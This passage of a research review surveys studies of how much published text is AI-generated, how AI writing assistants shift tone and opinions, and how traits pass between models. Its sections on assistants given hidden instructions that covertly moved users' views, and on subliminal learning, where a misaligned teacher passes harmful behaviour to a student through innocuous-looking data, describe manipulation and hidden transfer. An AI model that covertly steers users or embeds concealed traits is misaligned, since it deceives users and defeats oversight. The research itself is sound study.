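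- **Desklib** did well on length and model family but less well in French, Japanese and Mandarin.
- **Pangram 3** made no errors on texts of more than 50 words in any of the languages. It missed text from two early OpenAI models, which few people used after ChatGPT appeared.

The researchers chose Pangram over Desklib because it handled code and other languages better. Neither advantage mattered much for this sample, since they had removed the code and kept only English text. The tests at different text lengths were small, with 20 AI and 20 human texts in each length band. A detector that gets all 20 right could still have a true error rate of up to about 14%. The AI texts came straight from a model, so the tests provide little evidence of how well a detector catches edited drafts.

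Pangram classified almost none of the pages from before ChatGPT as AI-generated or AI-assisted, but roughly 35% of those from mid-2025. Some of the mid-2025 pages may be older, because a page can exist before the Archive first saves it. In that case, the true share among new pages would be higher. A single paragraph may also not be representative of the rest of its page.

Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* gives the highest figure. Graphite, a marketing firm that helps companies appear in search results, has a commercial interest in the subject. It ran 55,400 English articles and lists from Common Crawl, dated between January 2020 and March 2026, through Pangram, GPTZero and Copyleaks. Graphite counted an article as "primarily AI-generated" if a detector attributed most of it to AI or, for GPTZero, if the verdict was "AI" or "mixed". The share, averaged over the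 three detectors, reached 35.9% within a year of ChatGPT's release, 48% within two years, and 49.9% in the first quarter of 2026.

Graphite tested the detectors more thoroughly than many academic studies do. It had GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 each write 2,000 articles from short summaries of human ones. On average, Pangram missed 1.4% of these articles, Copyleaks 2.0% and GPTZero 0.1%. On 15,700 articles dated before ChatGPT, the detectors' false positive rates were between 1.4% and 1.8%. Correcting for error rates this low hardly changes the estimated share of AI-influenced articles, but Graphite did not test AI drafts that people had edited. If the detectors caught only 80% of the AI-influenced articles people actually publish, and flagged half of a collection, about 62% of that collection would be AI-influenced.

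Pangram's false positive rate of 1.8% is surprisingly high for a commercial version. In the newspaper study, it flagged only five of 5,029 opinion articles from before December 2022. Some of the false positives Graphite counted may be correct detections, because the old articles come from a March 2026 crawl, and a site can rewrite an article with AI but keep the original date. The newspaper researchers found a reporter who had similarly republished old stories in versions that Pangram flagged.

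The AI share in Graphite's data has stayed close to 50% since early 2025. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* treats this as a sign that the feared takeover has not happened, and Graphite suggests that publishers found AI articles did poorly in search. Both interpretations assume that the detectors remained equally sensitive. If newer models were harder to recognise, or people edited their drafts more, the share could have stayed level while AI use grew. Graphite's tests are evidence against newer models being harder to recognise, at least for the three models it tried, but not against people editing more.

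### Newspapers, philosophy papers and government documents

Studies of narrower collections can show who uses AI. The newspaper study covered 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers published online between June and September 2025. Pangram labelled 5.2% of them AI-generated and 3.9% mixed, or 9.1% in total. The share was 9.3% at papers with a circulation below 100,000 and 1.7% at larger ones. It was highest for weather, at 27.7%, and low for articles about war or crime. One owner, Advance Publications, used AI for 81% of its weather reports. Only seven of the 200 flagged articles that the researchers checked by hand disclosed any AI use.

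The share was 31% in languages other than English, compared with 8% in English. Machine translation of human articles could have caused the difference, so the researchers had GPT-4.1 translate 300 English articles into 12 languages and ran Pangram again on the translations. Pangram's scores fell by 13% on average, and translation was much more likely to make it miss AI text than to make it flag human text. The higher share is therefore probably real, although the researchers tested only one translation model.

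At the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal*, 4.6% of opinion articles showed AI use, compared with 0.7% of other articles. Most of these opinion articles were by guests such as politicians and executives, and almost none were by regular columnists. A label for a whole article can miss AI-generated passages. In the same study, Pangram classified one local news story as human although it contained an apparently AI-generated quotation, which a source had probably supplied to the reporter.

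Noichl estimates that a model wrote or edited about 12% of philosophy text in 2026. This is the share of text that scored above the detector's threshold, not the share of papers. Noichl examined 11,954 published papers from 2021 to 2026, as well as preprints, which authors post without a journal's review. Noichl used the open detector MELD instead of Pangram, which would have cost about five dollars per paper. Correcting for the 1% false positive rate that Noichl accepted and the 99.7% sensitivity that MELD's developers measured lowers the estimate to 11%. The true sensitivity is probably lower, since Noichl suspects that MELD is weaker than Pangram on the newest models.

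Atkinson and O'Bryan studied 3,068 government documents from four American and six Chinese sources. They averaged the fraction of each document that Pangram attributed to AI, giving every source equal weight. By early 2026, the average was 5% for the American sources (95% confidence interval 1% to 11%) and 7% for the Chinese ones (2% to 12%). The difference between the countries is well within the margin of error.

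Only four of the ten sources showed a statistically significant sign of AI use. China's internet regulator had the highest average, 13%, followed by its science ministry at 11% and *Military Review*, a US Army journal, at 10%. Documents about AI in the Federal Register, where the US government publishes its rules, showed no sign of AI use. Neither did news from the White House science office, but there were only five of these documents for 2026.

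### Why the figures differ

| Study | What it counted | Period | What counts as AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | English web pages of any age | July 2026 | A score of at least 0.2 | 10% |
| Pew Research Center | Dated pages published since ChatGPT | July 2026 | A score of at least 0.2 | 35% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | Newly archived pages, one per host | Mid-2025 | AI-generated or AI-assisted | 35% |
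| Graphite | New articles and lists | Early 2026 | Most of the text | 50% |
| *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* | Newspaper articles | Summer 2025 | AI-generated or mixed | 9.1% |
| Noichl | Text in philosophy papers | 2026 | Any AI-like text | 12% |
| Atkinson and O'Bryan | Average fraction of a document | Early 2026 | Passages flagged | 5% and 7% |

The age of the pages explains much of the difference between Pew's 10% and the higher figures for the web. A detector that flags 35% of pages written since ChatGPT and 1% of older ones would flag 10% of the snapshot if about a quarter of its pages were new. If half were new, an overall share of 10% would mean that the detector flagged only 19% of the new pages, and that pages with a publication date in their code contained unusually many AI texts. This is plausible, because such dates are more common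 on blogs and news sites than on, say, product pages. Nobody knows the age of most pages, so the share among all new pages could be well below 35%.

The two 35% figures measure different things. Dolezal and colleagues estimated the share among pages that had just appeared in mid-2025, while Pew's figure covers dated pages from more than three and a half years. Pew presents the match as support, and the figures are broadly compatible, but pages from 2023 should lower Pew's figure and pages from 2026 should raise it.

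Graphite looked only at articles and lists with code that marks a page as an article for search engines. Site owners often add this code to attract visitors from search, and such sites have a strong reason to produce text cheaply and in bulk. Graphite's figure is therefore probably higher than it would be for all new pages. Newspapers also publish articles, but they have editors and a reputation to lose, which may be why their share is so much lower.

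The estimate also depends on how much weight each site gets. Common Crawl can include many pages from one large site, while the Internet Archive sample has at most one page per host. If small new sites use AI more than large established ones, just as small newspapers use it more than large ones, taking one page per host will raise the estimate.

How a study counts mixed text can also change its result by a large factor. If the newspaper researchers had counted only fully AI-generated articles, their total would have been 5.2% instead of 9.1%. For opinion articles in the three national papers, where 86.5% of the flagged articles were mixed, the share would have fallen from 4.6% to about 0.6%. This choice matters less in Graphite's data, because GPTZero labelled only 6.4% of articles "mixed" and Pangram found AI-assisted text in 1.9%. Online publishers may rarely edit their AI drafts, or the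 detectors may rarely recognise the edited ones as mixed.

An average fraction of AI text, such as the one for government documents, avoids the need for a whole-document cut-off. But like an average EditLens score, it doesn't show how the AI text is distributed.

### Mostly one company's detectors

Pangram's detectors produced the results for web pages, newspapers and government documents, and contributed a third of Graphite's average. If they fail to recognise text from a new model, all these results will be too low. Nakajima and Mizuno found this failure in a controlled test, where Pangram missed most of the abstracts that Muse-Glimmer had rewritten.

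Most of these measurements also come from people with some connection to the company. Emi and Spero, who developed Pangram, co-wrote the newspaper study. Pangram partly funded the study of government documents and gave Dolezal and colleagues a research grant, which they applied for only after choosing the detector. These ties are not evidence that anyone distorted a result, and such large studies may be affordable only with free access.

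Copyleaks and GPTZero provide some independent support for Pangram's results, showing much the same rise and levelling off in Graphite's data. An earlier Graphite study that used only one detector gave results 3.3 percentage points higher on average, so the choice of detector affects the estimates, but not enough to change the overall pattern.

Huang and colleagues ran their own detector on scientific papers that contain a mathematical proof. They took one proof and one ordinary passage from each paper and set the threshold to flag only one human passage in 10,000. In 2026, the detector flagged between 12.5% and 42.5% of passages, depending on the field and the type of passage. So AI text is common in these papers, and this finding does not depend on Pangram.

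Independent detectors also miss some kinds of AI text. *MELD* (2026), the paper that introduced the detector Noichl used, reports that the flagged share of preprints on artificial intelligence fell from 47% in January to 30% in June 2026. AI researchers are unlikely to have cut their use of AI by a third in five months. The fall coincided with a change in the detector's energy score, a measure often used to recognise unfamiliar input. A plausible explanation is that many authors switched to newer models whose text MELD did not recognise.

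### Why word counts give higher figures for science

The excess-word method described in the previous section gives an AI share of 89% for biomedical papers from December 2025, while detectors' figures for scientific and philosophical writing are mostly between 10% and 45%. The two approaches can give similar results when researchers apply them to the same kind of text, so this gap doesn't necessarily mean that word counts overestimate AI use or that detectors miss most AI text.

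Elazar and Antoniak did this with computer-science abstracts from a preprint server. The table compares Pangram with their word-frequency estimates, which they corrected for false positives.

| Abstracts | Year | Word frequencies | Pangram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review papers | 2023 | 12.9% | 7.4% |
| Review papers | 2025 | 28.2% | 43.3% |
| Other papers | 2023 | 6.2% | 2.7% |
| Other papers | 2025 | 18.9% | 23.3% |

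The word-frequency estimates were higher than Pangram's in 2023 but lower by 2025. The 43.3% is based on only about 100 review papers, so its standard error is around five percentage points, but the gap is too large to be due to chance alone. Elazar and Antoniak also counted Pangram's verdict "possibly AI" as AI, which raises Pangram's figures. Their word-frequency estimates are too low if the method misses any AI text.

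The 89% figure is high mainly because Holzwarth and colleagues count a full paper as AI-influenced if a model changed any part of it. The same method gives 40% for random 255-word passages, which is close to the upper end of the range Huang and colleagues found for passages, although the fields and dates differ.

Counting only papers that are mostly AI-influenced could give a very different result for the same papers. Suppose AI influenced 89% of papers and 40% of all passages. If those passages were spread evenly among the affected papers, about 45% of each paper would be AI-influenced, and none would count as mostly AI. If instead they made up just over half of as many papers as possible, with only a few in the other affected papers, nearly 80% of papers could count. The definition alone could therefore explain almost any gap between the two kinds of estimate.

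AI text clusters in some papers and is sparse in others. *MELD* reports that in 2026, if one part of a paper was flagged, another part of that paper was 1.9 times as likely as the average part to be flagged.

Detectors flag fewer papers when run on full texts than on abstracts. Elazar and Antoniak ran Pangram on the full text of 430 papers whose abstracts it had flagged, and it flagged only 57.9% of them. Some authors evidently use AI for the abstract but write most of the paper themselves. Based on this check, the flagged shares for 2025 were 26% of review papers and 16% of other papers. These are lower limits because the researchers did not check the full text of papers with unflagged abstracts, some of which probably contain AI text elsewhere.

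Detectors and word counts also respond differently to light editing. If a model polishes a paragraph and adds "crucial" and "insights", those words count towards the excess even if the author wrote the rest. A detector may score the same paragraph below its threshold, especially if the developers set that threshold to avoid false accusations. Researchers usually report the flagged share without correcting for such misses, but Holzwarth and colleagues designed their method to estimate the total.

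Part of the gap comes from comparing different writers. Many of the biomedical papers are by authors who don't write in their first language, and the estimate for mainly English-speaking countries is about half that for the rest. The philosophy sample probably has a larger share of native speakers and comes from a field where the prose is much of the work. Dates also matter, because most of the detector studies that Holzwarth and colleagues list for comparison used text from 2023, and their estimates of 4% to 13% are close to the word-frequency estimate of 9% for biomedical abstracts that year.

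Errors in either method could explain the remaining difference, and they probably have opposite effects. The word-frequency estimates are too high if scientists have adopted marker words in their own writing, and the flagged shares are too low if detectors miss text from newer models and lightly edited passages. A sample of recent papers with complete records of how people wrote them would show how large each error is, but the largest collection with such records described so far, AITDNA, contains 362 short texts and no published papers.

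## Traits measured in AI-influenced public writing

Web pages that a detector flags as AI are more positive in tone and more similar to one another in meaning than other pages. Experiments confirm that writing assistants can change the tone, opinions and cultural references in what people write. In public text, however, a model's influence is hard to separate from differences between the people who use it and those who don't, and detection errors distort comparisons between flagged and unflagged text. Tracing a trait to one model is harder still, partly because leading models change writing in similar ways.

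### Six tests on the web

Dolezal and colleagues also used their sample of newly archived pages, the source of the 35% estimate, to test six common beliefs about AI text. For each month, they calculated the average amount of AI text and a measure of the pages, such as the share with a positive tone, then correlated the two monthly series. In the table, *p* is the chance of a correlation at least as strong as the one observed if no real link exists.

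| Belief about the effect of AI text | Monthly measure | Correlation | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas and viewpoints become less varied | Similarity in meaning between pairs of pages | 0.47 | 0.004 |
| Writing becomes more cheerful | Share of pages with a positive tone | 0.56 | 0.0003 |
| Factual errors become more common | Share of claims that fact-checkers refuted | −0.19 | 0.27 |
| Pages cite fewer outside sources | Outbound links per 1,000 words | −0.12 | 0.48 |
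| Text becomes longer but emptier | How much the text shrinks under file compression | −0.02 | 0.89 |
| Individual styles give way to a uniform voice | Similarity in style between pairs of pages | 0.24 | 0.17 |

Only the first two results are statistically significant. A direct comparison of pages also found that AI pages were more positive in tone and more similar to each other in meaning. The average score for positive tone was 0.70 for AI pages and 0.34 for the others. The average similarity in meaning was 0.070 between AI pages and 0.053 between the others, on a scale where identical texts score 1.

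Both similarity figures are low because random web pages are mostly about unrelated subjects. The measure depends heavily on topic and would rise if AI pages covered fewer topics, even if they expressed just as many viewpoints. The effect on the web as a whole is also small. If 35% of pages are AI-influenced, only 12% of random pairs consist of two such pages. If mixed pairs are no more alike than pairs of human-written pages, average similarity would rise by about 4%.

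The main weakness of the monthly correlations is that the amount of AI text rose through most of the period, so anything else that drifted upward over the same 33 months would correlate with it, including changes in the kinds of site the Internet Archive saved. The *p*-values are also calculated as if each month were an independent observation, which is doubtful for series that change gradually. Correlating month-to-month changes would be a better test.

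The direct comparison doesn't depend on the trend, but it may compare different kinds of pages. For example, marketing pages were presumably cheerful before ChatGPT, and their owners have good reasons to use AI. But if cheerful sites had only switched to AI, the web as a whole would not have become more positive. So the monthly rise in positivity is some evidence of a real change in tone, unless the number of cheerful sites was growing anyway.

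The four null results are weak evidence that AI text has no effect. With 33 months of data, a correlation has to reach about 0.34 to be significant, and the 0.24 for style is compatible with a true correlation as high as 0.54. In the test of factual accuracy, fifty people each checked claims from five pages, so the test covered at most 250 pages, or fewer than eight a month. Chance variation in samples this small could easily hide a moderate rise in errors.

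It is also unclear what the style test measured. In their results, Dolezal and colleagues describe a comparison of "writing style embeddings", lists of numbers that represent style. In their methods, they describe the overlap between the three-character sequences in two pages. That overlap depends on subject as well as style, since two pages about dogs will both contain "dog". A uniform voice was the most widely held of the six beliefs, with 83% of the American adults surveyed leaning towards agreement, and this test does little to refute it. Baumler and colleagues did find that people's edited AI drafts were more alike than their unaided writing. (The definition of the compression measure also changes direction between the two places, but a correlation of −0.02 means the same either way.)

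### Assistants with a deliberate slant

Experiments avoid most of these problems because researchers control who receives AI help. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others saw suggestions from GPT-3, an early language model, whenever they paused. The researchers gave the model a hidden instruction to argue for one side. When participants argued strongly for the other side, its suggestions tended to support their view, so the researchers added a second hidden instruction just before each participant's latest sentence.

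*Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) reports that people with a biased assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with it. They were also more likely to express that opinion in a survey afterwards. The researchers deliberately chose a strong slant to find out what was possible, so the size of the effect is weak evidence of how much ordinary assistants influence people.

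Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others ran two follow-up experiments with 2,582 participants, which Dolan (2026) describes in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first, suggestions in favour of standardized testing moved participants' attitudes by nearly half a point on a five-point scale. Reading the same arguments as a list had a weaker effect. In the second, participants' opinions on topics such as fracking and the death penalty, recorded weeks earlier, moved towards the position the suggestions supported, while the control group's did not. Warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, made no difference.

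Roughly 30% of participants in the first experiment accepted none of the suggested words, yet their attitudes shifted too. This is the most important result for detection because it suggests that an assistant can influence a text without contributing any of its wording. The comparison is less secure than the main one, since these participants chose to reject the suggestions. A detector would correctly classify such a text as human, and anyone comparing flagged texts with unflagged ones would count the model's opinion as a human trait. Something similar happens when people pick up marker words from chatbots and use them in speech.

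*Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests how this happens. Participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but an opinionated assistant had chosen which ideas they considered. When they adapted a suggestion to their own tone and experience, the assistant's framing stayed in the text. The study was not designed to establish cause and effect, but its explanation fits the experimental results well.

### Ordinary assistants

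A model can also shift people's writing when nobody has given it an opinion. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, recruited 60 people in India and 58 in the United States. Participants wrote about a favourite food, a public figure and a festival, and wrote an email asking their boss for leave. About half received suggestions from GPT-4o. Indian participants who received them wrote more like Americans, mentioned more Western things, and described Indian food and festivals as an outsider might. The groups were small, with between 24 and 36 people in each. Each person wrote either with AI or without it, so the study can't show how any one person's writing changed.

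*How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) compared people's own writing with AI-assisted writing by the same people. In the main study, 1,501 British adults each wrote paragraphs on three political questions. For each question, Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then produced another paragraph from the writer's own material, and the writer could edit it until it reflected their opinion. About 10,000 other people rated the paragraphs without knowing that AI was involved.

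The AI-assisted paragraphs made their writers seem 4.5 points more extreme, 7.8 points more confident and 9.6 points more optimistic on scales from 0 to 100. They also conveyed less anger. The same people supplied both versions, so differences between AI users and other people can't explain these shifts. The optimism result makes it more plausible that AI text caused at least part of the positive shift on the web.

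Human review did little to reduce these shifts. Writers edited only 23% of the AI paragraphs, mostly lightly, and preferred the AI version to their own in 63% of cases. The shifts were smaller when the model had more human text to work with. Across the 20 scales, the average change was 10.5 points when the model received only a number showing how far the writer agreed with a proposal, and 6.0 points when it received the writer's full paragraph with a request to improve it. AI-edited text can evidently carry a model's traits too.

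The assistants also made writers seem more alike on 22 of the 29 qualities that readers judged. Readers rated writers whose own paragraphs sounded unconfident about 18 points more confident with an assistant, while writers who already sounded confident gained fewer than three points. This is better evidence for a uniform voice than the web study, though it concerns readers' impressions of political paragraphs.

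Developers may not remove the unwanted traits, because writers seem to like what comes with them. Röttger and colleagues generated several paragraphs and chose the one closest to the writer's predicted stance, which reduced the shift towards extreme opinions by 55%. The share of writers who preferred the AI version then fell from 59% to 49%, probably because the chosen paragraphs also seemed less clear and confident. Instructing the model to preserve the writer's stance did not work.

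### Peer reviews and grant proposals

Outside an experiment, people choose whether to use AI, so texts written with and without it may differ for other reasons. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) studied this problem in reviews for machine-learning conferences. It used the mixture model described earlier to estimate the AI share of each text, and classed a review or paper as AI-assisted if the estimate exceeded 15%.

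At ICLR in 2024 and 2025, human-written papers received an average score of 5.37 out of 10 in AI-assisted reviews and 5.12 in other reviews. The gap was larger for AI-assisted papers, which averaged 4.78 in AI-assisted reviews and 4.15 in other reviews. Reviewers who used AI appeared to favour authors who did the same.

Sharma and colleagues then compared reviews of the same paper for the 10,945 papers that had received both kinds of review. AI-assisted reviews were still more generous, by 0.24 points for human-written papers and 0.34 for AI-assisted ones, but the difference between these gaps was no longer statistically significant. Most of the apparent favouritism arose because AI-assisted reviews are lenient towards weak papers in general, and AI-assisted papers are more often weak.

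This comparison holds the paper constant but not the reviewer. Lenient or hurried people may be more likely to use AI, which could produce the remaining gap without any influence from the model. To see how the model scores papers on its own, the researchers had GPT-4o review papers from ICLR 2025. It gave nearly all of them a 6 or a 7 regardless of quality, and scored human-written papers 1.6 points higher than human reviewers did. Scores this much higher could have caused the 0.24-point gap, but this test doesn't prove that they did.

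Their analysis of metareviews, in which a senior researcher recommends whether to accept a paper, shows why such proof matters. When reviewers' scores were similar, the odds of acceptance were about 24% higher for papers with an AI-assisted metareview. A bias in the model towards acceptance does not seem to explain this, because GPT-4o on its own recommended accepting only 19% of a sample of papers, of which the conference had accepted 47%. Metareviewers may instead use AI more often when they recommend acceptance.

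*Impact of large language models on peer review opinions* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared what reviewers discussed in 9,775 apparently AI-assisted reviews from ICLR 2024 and 2025, a machine-learning conference, with what they discussed in the same number of reviews from ICLR 2023. The 2023 reviewers finished before ChatGPT's release. The AI-assisted reviews gave more space to summary and less to originality and clarity. The differences were small at NeurIPS, another machine-learning conference.

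This design is even worse at separating the effect of AI use from differences between reviewers. ICLR had more than twice as many papers in 2025 as in 2023, so it needed many new reviewers, who may write differently whether or not they use AI. Wu and colleagues also conclude that AI assistance has little effect on scores, because the topics mentioned in AI-assisted reviews hardly correlate with the scores in those reviews (between −0.05 and 0.06). But this compares AI-assisted reviews only with one another, so the correlations would be the same even if AI assistance raised every score by one point.

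*The Rise of Large Language Models* (Qian, Wen and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to isolating AI use by comparing grant proposals that the same investigators submitted to two American funding agencies, the National Science Foundation and the National Institutes of Health. When an investigator's abstract showed more AI use, its content was closer to what the agency had funded the year before. Among National Science Foundation awards, distinctiveness was about five percentile points lower at high AI use than at low AI use.

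Stable differences between people can't explain this result. Changes in wording probably can't either, because abstracts from 2021 were about as distinctive after a model rewrote them. However, the same person may rely on AI more for a routine project than for an original one, and Qian and colleagues describe the link only as a correlation.

### How detection errors change the result

These studies of public text all depend on labels or scores that are sometimes wrong. Two quantities determine how much wrong labels affect a comparison of two groups. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged texts that are AI-influenced, and the negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of unflagged texts that are human-written.

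Suppose a trait averages $\mu_1$ in AI-influenced texts and $\mu_0$ in human ones. If errors are unrelated to the trait, the flagged texts average

$$\text{PPV}\,\mu_1+(1-\text{PPV})\,\mu_0,$$

and the unflagged texts average

$$(1-\text{NPV})\,\mu_1+\text{NPV}\,\mu_0.$$

Subtracting the second from the first gives

$$\text{observed difference}=(\text{PPV}+\text{NPV}-1)\,(\mu_1-\mu_0).$$

In a set of 1,000 texts, half of them AI-influenced, a detector with a sensitivity of 50% and a false positive rate of 1% would flag 250 AI-influenced texts and five human ones, so PPV would be 250/255, or 0.98. It would leave 250 AI-influenced and 495 human texts unflagged, so NPV would be 495/745, or 0.66. The factor is about 0.64, so a true difference of ten points would appear as 6.4. If these rates applied to the peer reviews, the gap of 0.24 points would represent a true gap of about 0.38.

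The factor also depends on how common AI-influenced text is, as the table shows for a false positive rate of 1%.

| Share of texts that are AI-influenced | Factor at 50% sensitivity | Factor at 90% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| 10% | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| 50% | 0.64 | 0.90 |
| 80% | 0.33 | 0.71 |

Many flagged texts are human when AI text is rare, and many unflagged texts are AI-influenced when it is common. Suppose the true difference between AI-influenced and human text stays at ten points. With a sensitivity of 50%, the measured difference between flagged and unflagged texts would shrink from 7.9 to 3.3 points as the AI share grew from 10% to 80%. A researcher could easily mistake this for AI writing becoming more like human writing.

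The advantage of Wu and colleagues' use of old reviews is that the comparison texts are almost certainly human, so NPV is close to 1 and the factor is roughly PPV. However, they have to compare reviews from different years.

### Why editing breaks the correction

Dividing the observed difference by the factor gives the true difference only if the detector's errors are unrelated to the trait. Editing makes this unlikely, because the detector tends to flag the least edited AI drafts, which probably also keep most of the model's tone.

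Suppose half the texts in a collection began as AI drafts. Half of these drafts are unedited and score 10 points above human writing on some trait. The other half are heavily edited and score 4 points above it, so the true average difference is 7 points. If the detector flags exactly the unedited drafts, the flagged texts average 10 points above human writing. A third of the unflagged texts are edited drafts, so the unflagged group averages 1.3 points above it. The observed difference is 8.7 points, which is already too large. Dividing by the factor, here 0.67, raises it to 13, which is nearly twice the true value and larger than the difference for unedited drafts alone.

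The size of this error depends on the trait. If people rewrite a draft's sentences but keep its opinion, the edited and unedited drafts express that opinion equally strongly, and the correction still works. The correction is more likely to fail for tone, which depends on the words they replace.

A detector can also respond to the trait being measured. For example, "commendable" is a marker word in conference reviews, but it also expresses praise. A method that relies on such words may be more likely to flag a favourable human review than a harsh one, which would make AI-assisted reviews seem generous even if AI had no effect on their generosity. Sharma and colleagues also applied word frequencies from abstracts of computer-science papers to reviews, which adds to the uncertainty of their labels.

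### Tracing a trait to one model

To trace a trait to a particular model, researchers have to show that the model influenced the text and that the trait is more typical of this model than of others. The second condition often fails. In Röttger and colleagues' experiment, Claude, DeepSeek and ChatGPT all shifted readers' impressions significantly in the same direction on 18 of the 20 scales, and no two models had significant effects in opposite directions. The average shifts were 8.8, 8.7 and 8.6 points. An unusually confident and optimistic paragraph may suggest that someone used AI, but it is almost no evidence of which model they used.

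Wording is more distinctive. Nakajima and Mizuno's detectors recognised the models they had trained on but missed most rewrites by some newer ones, so different models must leave different traces. *SiBot* describes a system that attributes English text to its source with 92.38% accuracy, so about one verdict in 13 is wrong. Its developers consider the system too unreliable for disciplinary decisions and warn that they have not tested it on informal or creative human writing.

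That error rate matters most for uncommon models. Suppose a system with this accuracy chooses among ten sources and spreads its errors evenly over the wrong ones, and one model produced 1% of the texts in a collection. Only about half of the texts attributed to that model would come from it.

There is little direct evidence on how well attribution works on edited text. In theory, if people edit drafts the same way regardless of which model wrote them, editing can't make two models easier to tell apart and will usually make it harder. Suppose the best possible system can tell two equally common models apart with 92.5% accuracy. If people then rewrote half the drafts so thoroughly that nothing distinguished the two models, its accuracy would fall to about 71%, because it could only guess on the rewritten half.

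Editing with a second model could be more misleading because it adds that model's wording to the text. A system might then correctly identify the model that polished an essay, even though the essay's opinion came from the model that drafted it or the person who asked for it.

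## Traits passed on to models trained on AI-written text

A language model can acquire a trait from text written by another model even if the text is unrelated to the trait, an effect called subliminal learning. The effect is strongest when the two models share a starting point and one model wrote all the training text. Neither condition normally holds for a model trained from scratch on the public web, so the experiments show that such transfer is possible, but not how much of it occurs in web-trained models.

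Many traits that are visible in the text can also pass from model to model. A model trained on a large amount of cheerful prose will tend to write cheerful prose, and anyone can find the cause by reading the training text. Subliminal learning is harder to trace because reading the text doesn't reveal the trait.

### A love of owls in lists of numbers

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, described the first experiments. The model that produces the training text is the teacher, and the model that learns from it is the student. The main experiment had five steps:

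1. The researchers gave a copy of a model a trait, such as a love of owls, either through a hidden instruction or through further training. This copy was the teacher.
2. The teacher continued short lists of numbers.
3. A program discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers in the requested format.
4. The researchers fine-tuned the original model on the remaining lists, meaning that they trained it further on them. This was the student, which never saw the hidden instruction.
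5. They asked the student to name its favourite animal, in many different wordings.

*LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (Nature Asia, 2026), a summary of the version published in *Nature*, reports that the student named the teacher's favourite animal or tree over 60% of the time, compared with 12% for a student whose teacher had no favourite. The second student served as a control, because training on thousands of number lists could change a model's answers about animals for reasons unrelated to the teacher's preference.

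The same thing happened with a misaligned teacher, one that behaves in harmful ways its developers did not intend. Its student gave harmful answers even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. In another test, the teacher wrote out its reasoning on math problems, and the researchers kept only reasoning that was correct and looked harmless. The student still became misaligned, while students of well-behaved teachers did not.

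Cloud and colleagues tried to find the traits in the training data by asking language models to classify it, showing a model examples, and reading many samples themselves. None of these methods worked reliably.

The trait can also be a skill. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher model to count letters in words and then had it answer ordinary instructions. A student model trained on those answers became better at counting letters, while a control student trained on answers from a teacher without this skill stayed at the original accuracy of 26.6%.

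### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps explain the effect. A simplified version starts with a model that has parameters θ and gives the output *f*(*x*, θ) for an input *x*. The teacher and student start with the same parameters, and training then changes the teacher's by a small amount Δ. The teacher's output now differs from the student's by about *J*Δ, where *J* is the matrix of rates at which each output changes with each parameter.

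Suppose the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference between the two outputs. With a step of size η, its parameters change by $\eta J^{\top}J\Delta$. Multiplying this by the teacher's own change shows whether the two point the same way:

$$\Delta^{\top}\big(\eta J^{\top}J\Delta\big)=\eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^{2}\ge 0.$$

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves in the opposite direction to the teacher, and it moves in the teacher's direction whenever their outputs differ. The calculation doesn't depend on the subject of *x*, so even lists of numbers can pass on the trait. But the calculation fails if the models start from different parameters, because their outputs then differ for many reasons besides the teacher's trait.

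The theorem covers only a single small training step, and the student could move in the teacher's direction without acquiring the particular trait. It also doesn't directly cover a teacher that has its trait only because of a hidden instruction, since that teacher's parameters are identical to the student's.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for that case in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. An instruction such as "You love owls" shifts the teacher's internal activity in a roughly constant direction, and the student can imitate the teacher's numbers by learning the same shift. This explains some of the failures to transfer a preference through training. Preferences for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs did not transfer, and adding the corresponding direction to a model by hand did not make it favour the animal either. A direction from one model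 was also less helpful for predicting another model's text, so transfer between different models would probably be weaker.

In their first tests, Cloud and colleagues found no reliable transfer from GPT-4.1 nano to Qwen2.5, a model from another company. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did pass traits to each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same earlier version. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, the version in *Nature*, therefore describes the effect as limited to models with the same or "behaviourally matched" starting points.

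Even that limit was too strict. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) repeated the number experiment in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, using small open models whose training histories are public. The table shows how often a student's preference for the teacher's animal exceeded that of every control student. By chance alone, this would rarely happen in more than 5% of runs. The last column gives the typical rise in the runs where this happened.

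| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median rise in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting parameters, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting parameters, data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

Traits therefore do transfer between unrelated models, at least between these small ones, but the effect is usually tiny. The strongest of these cases often came after training so long that the student's general language ability had begun to decline.

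Tang and colleagues also tested what carries the signal. They replaced every number in the teacher's lists with a random one, drawn according to how often each number appeared at the start of those lists. In one family of models, 40% to 92% of the transfer remained. A slight shift in frequencies can evidently be enough for transfer, just as a slight shift in how often common words appear can reveal AI use in a large collection. In another family only 5% to 36% remained, and earlier tests on larger chat models found that shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect, so the order of the numbers must matter more in those models.

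### From numbers to ordinary prose

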